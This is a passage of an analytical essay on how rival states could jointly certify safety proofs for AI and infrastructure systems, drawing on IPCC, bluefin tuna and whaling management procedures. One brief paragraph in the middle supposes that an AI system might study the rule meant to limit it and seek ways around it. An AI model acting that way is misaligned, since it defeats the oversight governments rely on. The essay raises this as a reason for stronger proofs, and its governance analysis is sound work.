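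The committee recommended an algorithm that needs only past catches and estimates of abundance, with their uncertainties. The algorithm, which forms the core of the Revised Management Procedure, allows no whaling on a stock estimated at less than 54 per cent of its original size. Governments chose the most cautious of the options offered, which aims for a stock of about 72 per cent of its original size.

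In 1993 the IWC nevertheless declined to adopt the completed procedure, and the chair of the Scientific Committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The members accepted it in a resolution the following year, but the resolution changed no catch limits. The moratorium's limits of zero are part of the Schedule, a binding annex to the whaling treaty that members can amend only by a three-quarters majority.

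Members also wanted to agree first on a Revised Management Scheme, with rules for inspectors and observers on whaling ships. They had good reason: Russian scientists had recently revealed that Soviet fleets had falsified their catch records for decades, and the algorithm relies on those records. But many of the governments that wanted strict supervision also opposed all commercial whaling, and the moratorium stayed in force as long as the scheme was unfinished. The talks reached an impasse in 2006, and the IWC has never used the procedure to set a commercial catch limit.

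Governments did not need to weaken the science to get this result. Norway, which is not bound by the moratorium because it objected to it, has used the algorithm for its own hunt, with a less cautious target that permits larger catches. The algorithm can be used with either target, but it cannot resolve a government's objection that killing whales is wrong, because that objection does not depend on how many whales there are. States that agreed on a model of a data centre could likewise refuse to rely on any proof based on it if they objected to the data centre's purpose.

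### What changes when a method determines obligations

| | Inventory guidelines | Bluefin tuna procedure | Whaling procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments decided | Outline, overview chapter, whether use is mandatory | Objectives, choice of rule, final catch limits | Level of caution, whether to use it |
| Scientists kept | Equations and default factors | Operating models, tests, running the rule | Algorithm and tests |
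| Technical content changed for political reasons | No clear case; the dispute was about scope | Index weights, to avoid a drop in catches | No |
| Effect of binding consequences | Dispute over counting carbon removal | A 20% increase and a claim to uncounted catches | Governments never put it into effect |

Governments mostly did not change the technical core in these cases, probably in large part because changing an operating model requires persuading scientists from many countries and waiting years for new tests. Governments needed only to agree among themselves to raise the western bluefin limit by 20 per cent, since the tolerance was already in the text. Protecting a model from political editing therefore doesn't protect the result. For example, a state that has certified a cap on computing power could leave the model unchanged and announce that research computing does not count towards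 the cap.

The binding consequences also helped by giving other governments a reason to object. Canada, the EU and Japan answered the US letter within weeks. Each could show that the letter contradicted the assumptions of the tests, because the 2,568 tonnes, the 120 per cent tolerance and those assumptions were all in writing.

Fish stocks are easier to manage by model than AI systems would be. Scientists collect new data every year, and ICCAT reruns its rule every three years. If the models overestimate the stock, the indices should fall and the rule should reduce the catch while the stock still has time to recover. The rule's safety depends less on any one model being right than on repeated correction, which helps explain why governments can accept a 60 per cent probability. A certificate for a power grid's backup controllers could not be corrected in time if the first evidence of an error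 were a blackout.

Unlike tuna, an AI system might also study the rule meant to limit it and look for ways around it, as might a state that wants to exceed its cap. Tests on 2,304 simulated futures provide little evidence about the one future that an opponent would choose because the tests missed it. The possibility of such an opponent is the best argument for demanding a proof that covers every case in the model, but it also makes omissions from the model more dangerous than they are in a fishery.

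Fishers do change their behaviour, and even this limited human influence has disrupted one of the five eastern indices, which comes from Moroccan and Portuguese tuna traps. Fishing operations there changed so much that ICCAT's scientists had to leave out the figures for 2023 and 2024.

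## A procedure that could certify without rewriting

In the fisheries commissions, governments set the objectives and left the simulations of fish stocks to scientists. Certification between rival states could divide the work similarly. Governments would approve, line by line, what a certificate has to cover and how much risk they accept. They would not vote on proofs, and they would either accept the world model as a whole or return it with reasons.

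Nobody appears to have proposed this whole procedure. It combines IPCC practice with ideas from people who work on guaranteed safe AI, and most of its steps leave a choice open.

| Step | Who decides | What governments may change | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | Governments | Every line | IPCC outlines and summaries |
| Risk thresholds | Governments | Every number | Fisheries objectives |
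| World model | Authors write it; governments accept or return it | Nothing directly | IPCC acceptance of chapters |
| Disputed parts | Authors, with an appeal | They may add an alternative, with evidence | Kolly and Segerie |
| Proof | Each state's own software | Nothing | Dalrymple and colleagues |
| Expiry and revision | A date fixed in advance | The date, when they approve the scope | Proposals for AI treaties |

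### Plain language beside formal text

Suppose governments approve the sentence "No customer may use more than the agreed computing power in a month." An engineer could formalise "month" as a calendar month or as any 30-day period. Under the calendar version, a customer could use one full allowance in the last week of January and another in the first week of February, using twice the cap within a fortnight. A delegate who read only the sentence would probably miss this loophole.

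The screen would therefore show the sentence, the formal text and a short list of worked cases, including that customer's. Delegates would decide whether each case is allowed, and a program would check that the formal text gives the same answers. The tools that Ammann's programme is funding could help find such cases.

If someone later discovers that the sentence and the formal text disagree, the sentence should prevail because ministers agreed to it. Letting the formal text prevail would give operators certainty, since the proof is about that text. The certificate should stop covering the disputed kind of case until governments have decided it, and a state that built its system in good faith would need some time to adapt.

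A 2024 call for proposals from Ammann's programme suggests setting the thresholds with *societal risk curves*, borrowed from nuclear energy and aviation. Such a curve limits how often accidents of at least a given size may happen. For example, governments might allow accidents that kill ten or more people at most once in 10,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more at most once in a million years.

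Bargaining does much less harm to limits like these than to facts. When three contact groups compromised on the failure rates of backup controllers, they produced a contradiction. Upper limits on risk can't contradict each other, because a system with no risk would satisfy all of them. If one group set a stricter limit on accidents that kill at least ten people than another set on accidents that kill at least 100, the stricter limit would apply to both, since any accident that kills 100 people also kills ten.

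If governments can't agree on a maximum, the certificate could state the proven upper limit and each state could compare it with the maximum it accepts. A proven limit of 0.00136 a year would satisfy a state that accepts up to 0.0015 but not one that insists on 0.001. There would be no common standard, and on a shared power grid the strictest neighbour could still refuse to connect.

### Accepting the model or sending it back

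IPBES is the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research. As at the IPCC, governments approve the summary of each report line by line and accept the chapters. IPBES also has a rule worth copying: experts do not revise the draft in response to the written comments governments send before the plenary. Any concessions the authors make at that stage therefore happen in front of everyone. IPCC authors, by contrast, often soften statements before the session opens.

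A government that sent a model back would have to identify the part it disputes and supply evidence. The authors could then change the model or refuse. At the IPCC, the authors' power to refuse is only a custom, and making it a written right would protect authors who are tired or under pressure. The argument against such a right is that authors can be wrong, and a government has good reason to be wary of experts from a rival state.

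An appeal would deal with some of this. The IPCC normally assigns each chapter two to four review editors, none of whom can be an author of that chapter. They should normally include one member of the working group's elected leadership and one independent expert. For a world model, people in this role could hear appeals and decide only whether the evidence supports a requested change.

#### Showing what each change does

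Every requested change should come with a new calculation of the risk. Ammann describes software that could refuse to store a change without a proof and would identify which constraint two conflicting changes violate. Recalculating the risk only for contested changes would take less computation, but small uncontested changes can add up to a different result.

The procedure could require stronger evidence for changes that lower the calculated risk than for changes that raise it. A change that lowers the risk should need published data, because a mistake there produces a false certificate. A change that raises it could need less, perhaps a single incident or a demonstrated attack, because a mistake there mostly costs money. It should still need some evidence, or a state that wanted to block the certificate could invent hazards.

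The calculation also needs a system to run on, and governments may certify a model before anyone has built such a system. They could use sample designs instead, including unsafe ones. Before the authors start drafting, each state would deposit sealed designs that it knows to be unsafe, such as one with two backup controllers in the same basement or a data centre where one customer can open a hundred accounts. All of these should fail. If one passes, the model leaves out something important, even if no delegation asked for a deletion.

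This would catch some omissions from the first draft, which recalculation alone can't detect. It would work only for hazards that somebody has thought of and is willing to reveal. Intelligence services would presumably not disclose their best ideas for sabotage.

### Keeping both sides' versions

Evidence won't settle every dispute, but governments can require a proof to hold in every model in a set. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad suggested collecting different world models from different stakeholders.

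Imagine that two governments disagree about two facts in the sealed data centre. One thinks an intruder would need an hour to defeat a seal, the other ten minutes. One thinks the power meters are accurate to within 1 per cent, the other only to within 5. The authors keep all four combinations:

| | Meters within 1% | Meters within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Seal holds for an hour | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds |
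| Seal holds for ten minutes | Proof succeeds | No proof |

In an ordinary negotiation, the two sides might settle on 3 per cent, a figure that neither believes. Under this procedure, both governments can keep their opinions, and the operator can see that better meters or more frequent checks of the seals would solve the problem.

The number of models doubles with each dispute that has two versions, so ten such disputes give 1,024 models. Often one combination is plainly the worst and a proof for it covers the rest, but this shortcut fails when the disputes interact. Governments would therefore need a test for admitting an alternative version, such as support from the review editors or from experts outside the proposing state's alliance.

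An objection that failed this test would become a recorded dissent, as at the IPCC, but it should appear on the certificate itself. A state deciding whether to rely on a proof would then see who doubts it and why without reading the meeting minutes.

### Who has to agree

Consensus gives each rival the best reason to rely on the result, but it lets a single government block approval, as a few did with the GEO-7 summary. A qualified majority of, say, three quarters would prevent that. But nobody can make an outvoted state trust a proof, so the vote achieves little if that state is the rival the proof was written for.

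A third option is to let the main powers decide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. They want changes to require few parties, so that the agreement stays flexible, and each of the two powers to be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. Letting two powers decide would be fast, but they could easily agree to overlook a risk that falls on everyone else.

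Ammann observes that the value of a proof depends on how many parties will act on it. This suggests a fourth rule, under which a model takes effect only between the governments that accept it. Thirty states could start using a model while the others waited, without outvoting anyone. But states might end up using several incompatible models. The rule also fails when one particular state's acceptance is essential. For example, a cap on computing power is useless to one of the two rivals if the other won't accept it.

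It is probably best to require consensus on definitions, which everyone has to share, and make acceptance of models voluntary. Whatever the rule, it should count only governments that have had a chance to see the final text. The IPCC's February 2025 session in Hangzhou, China, ran more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). By the end, Jamaica was speaking for other small island states whose delegates had left, and Australia was the only South-West Pacific country still present. A certifying plenary could stop approving text at the scheduled hour, or give absent governments ten days to object in writing.

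### How long a certificate should last

The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The average gap is 6.6 years, and the latest was nine. The current cycle began in July 2023, according to the IPCC's website. Experts could first review a draft of the physical science report more than three years later, between August and October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

AI systems change much faster. As a measure of their progress in 2026, Ammann cites MirrorCode, a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics programs on its own. Human engineers would need an estimated two to 17 weeks. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

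Researchers who draft AI treaties expect frequent revision for this reason. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to limit the computing power used to train a model. In one, governments would meet at least once a year to reconsider the limit. Another paper it cites suggests revisions as often as "every couple of months". At that rate, governments would revise the limit about 40 times during an average IPCC cycle.

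An IPCC-style review could not keep up with frequent revisions to an AI world model. The IPCC's rules normally require at least six weeks for the first expert review, eight for the joint review by experts and governments, and eight for the final government review. Those 22 weeks don't include the time needed to write and revise the drafts, so even a plenary that did nothing else could handle at most two revisions a year.

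The parts of a certificate go out of date at different rates. The definition of a customer might last ten years, and the figure for a steel rack's strength might last longer. An assumption about how long an attacker with AI tools needs to find a flaw in a sensor's software could be wrong within months. Each assumption could have an expiry date. The plenary would review definitions and thresholds every few years, and the authors would update the rest under rules governments had already approved.

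Faster AI would also help with updates. The MirrorCode programs were longer than the 10,000-line model that a plenary would take about 730 hours to approve. If AI systems can rewrite and re-prove a model of that size in days, most of the remaining delay will come from people deciding whether to accept the new version.

What happens when a certificate expires matters as much as the expiry date. If the certificate lapses, a government that never wanted it only has to stall, much as disagreement over the IPCC's timetable has left too little time to meet the earlier dates. If the certificate stays valid, the owner of an outdated system can stall to keep it. A better default is to let the system keep running but have foreign inspectors visit every week until the parties renew the certificate. The owner would dislike the visits and the other side would dislike paying for them, so both would have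 a reason to finish the renewal.

An urgent revision could use the same default. Any state that relies on a certificate could add a hazard by showing evidence of it. Inspections would start if the owner did not supply a new proof within, for example, two weeks. Removing a hazard would always require the full procedure.

### Testing the design

Under this procedure, the government that owns the grid and wanted to delete common causes of failure from the model of two backup controllers can't do so. It can return the model and argue that the evidence for them is weak. If the authors refuse to remove them, it can offer an alternative model in which the controllers never share a cause of failure. But the original model stays in the set, and the proof has to succeed in both, so the system still fails certification.

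Adding a model to the set can never make a proof easier. This is the design's main protection against dilution but also its main weakness, because a government that wants no certificate can keep proposing pessimistic models. The procedure therefore lowers the risk of a false certificate but raises the risk that no certificate is issued when one should be. The second error is usually preferable because a state knows when it has no certificate.

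| Failure | What the procedure does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Governments can't edit the model; unsafe sample designs reveal gaps | Nobody has thought of the hazard, or nobody will reveal it |
| Vagueness | Each side's version becomes a separate, exact model | The plain sentence is vague and the worked cases are all easy ones |
| Contradiction | One team writes each model; nobody votes on or averages single lines; software tries to prove that 0 = 1 | The contradiction is too deeply buried for the software to find |
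| Deadlock | Willing governments go ahead; disputes become alternatives | An indispensable state refuses |
| Delay | Expired certificates lead to inspections | One side prefers inspections to a proof |

Deadlock is the problem this procedure handles worst. Governments that disagree about facts can still use the same proof, but the procedure can't give them a reason to want it. The International Whaling Commission accepted a sound algorithm but never used it to set a commercial catch limit, and this procedure would not have changed that.

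### Politics before the first draft

If governments can't edit the model, they will try to influence the people who write it and the instructions those people receive. At the IPCC, the leaders of each working group select its authors, so governments compete over who leads. Diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks show that before the 2008 elections the United States lobbied for its candidate, Chris Field, to co-chair the group on impacts, and against an Iranian as the other co-chair. It approached the IPCC's chair and several delegations, and promised to consider their preferences in return. Field was elected alongside Vicente Barros of Argentina. The lobbying shows that the United States considered the post important, though it doesn't show that Field's work favoured anyone.

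Outlines matter for a similar reason, because governments approve them line by line and can later treat them as a contract. When the IPCC approved its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, Saudi Arabia recorded its "substantial disagreement" with references to countries' national climate pledges, arguing that the Panel had agreed when it settled the outline to leave them out.

The outlines for the current assessment caused similar disputes in Hangzhou. Saudi Arabia opposed including tipping points, which it called uncertain, and *maladaptation* (measures against climate change that make people more vulnerable). It also said the IPCC should not be the "judge" of climate policies. Switzerland asked why the outline did not mention maladaptation. Merner, who attended for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports in *Delays and Disagreements* (2025) that the approved outlines omit maladaptation, the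 evaluation of past policies and all references to litigation, and largely avoid fossil fuels. The physical science outline kept most of its core concepts. Authors may still cover the missing subjects, because the outlines are only indicative.

The people writing a world model might have less freedom. If the outline covers "equipment failure", a bribed technician is out of scope, and the proof can succeed without accounting for her.

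Turning every exclusion into a stated assumption would partly solve this. If governments left out bribery, the certificate would have to say "assuming that nobody bribes the staff", so readers could see exactly how it had been narrowed. The sealed unsafe designs should also be exempt from the outline, so that a state could submit one that relies on bribery and show what the certificate misses by excluding it.

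A more direct remedy for biased author selection is to have two rivals each appoint a team and require a proof to succeed in both teams' models. The IPCC instead looks for balance within a single team, and its rules call for a range of views and normally at least two authors from developing countries. With two teams, a government could pack its own with loyalists, but the proof would still have to succeed in the other side's model. This fails only if both teams leave out the same thing, which could happen when both states use the same equipment or want the same exemption. A third team from other countries would make a shared omission less likely.

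### Two parties instead of 195

IPCC compromises depend heavily on countries that mediate between opposing sides, and a process limited to the United States and China would have none. Brazil and Ireland co-chaired the contact group on the report timetable in October 2026, and some of its seven options were bridging proposals, as Bomzan reports. In Hangzhou, a Kenyan delegate helped lead the huddle on the timetable, and Italy and Ireland offered a slightly longer schedule. Delegates from China and Spain led the talks on methods for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and the sea. The Netherlands proposed postponing the most disputed part until governments had reviewed more evidence.

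Two rivals arguing over a world model would also find it easier to use unrelated matters as leverage. In Hangzhou, the United Kingdom objected to admitting the Gas Exporting Countries Forum as an observer, and Saudi Arabia replied that it would then object to the other 16 applicants. The UK gave way after talking to members of the IPCC's Bureau. The two rivals could use tariffs or chip exports in the same way, and they would have no Bureau to calm them down.

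But the middle parties often fail to settle disputes, and none of the proposals just described did so in Hangzhou. The session produced a result because the chair, Jim Skea, had governments approve the outlines without the timetable. Governments reached a compromise on carbon removal eight months later in Lima, as Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reports, but they still have no timetable.

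A large plenary also has far more governments that can object. Suppose each of 195 governments has a 1 per cent chance of blocking a given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody blocks it is

0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. Two governments would do worse than this only if each blocked more than about 62 per cent of sentences, since 0.38² ≈ 0.14. Real objections come in groups, so the true figure for the IPCC is much higher, as its approved summaries show. Still, a small number of hostile parties is not obviously worse than a large number of mostly friendly ones.

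Two parties also need less from each other under this procedure, because their set would contain only two models. A set containing the preferred models of 195 governments might be impossible to satisfy. The rivals would still have to agree on the definitions and the cap, but they could invite a chair and facilitators from countries that both trust. Those countries would have a legitimate interest of their own, because an accident in either rival's system could reach them.

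### Text that delegates cannot read

Few delegates can read a formal language, so a government might approve a line because its translation sounded harmless and learn years later what it had agreed to.

Worked cases reduce this danger but don't remove it, since a drafter could choose cases that don't expose the trap. Each delegation should therefore be able to add its own cases. A second safeguard is to translate in both directions. After one team turns the sentence into formal text, another team that has never seen the sentence turns the formal text back into plain language. If the second team writes "calendar month" where the delegates meant any 30 days, the delegates can see the mistake before they approve the text.

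Reviewers can also read the model in small pieces. Kolly and Segerie describe tools for building world models from changes small enough for one expert in the subject to understand completely. A government would then need a few people who can each judge a part, rather than one person who can judge everything. ARIA aims to build a common language and platform for maintaining models and specifications and checking proofs, so small states would at least not have to learn several languages and platforms. Many of them would still depend on another country's experts, and the record should show which country's experts they relied on.

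Governments may not welcome plain language, however. IPCC experts proposed a plain-language summary for each chapter of the next physical science report. Ireland supported the idea in Hangzhou, but India and Saudi Arabia opposed it because the summaries would overlap with the Summary for Policymakers. Merner adds that some delegates feared the summaries would be too prescriptive, and the proposal failed. Scientists would have written those summaries, and governments would not have controlled the text. In a certifying plenary, governments would negotiate the plain text themselves, which should make it easier for them to accept but would also give them a reason to make it vague. The worked cases would then have to supply the missing precision.
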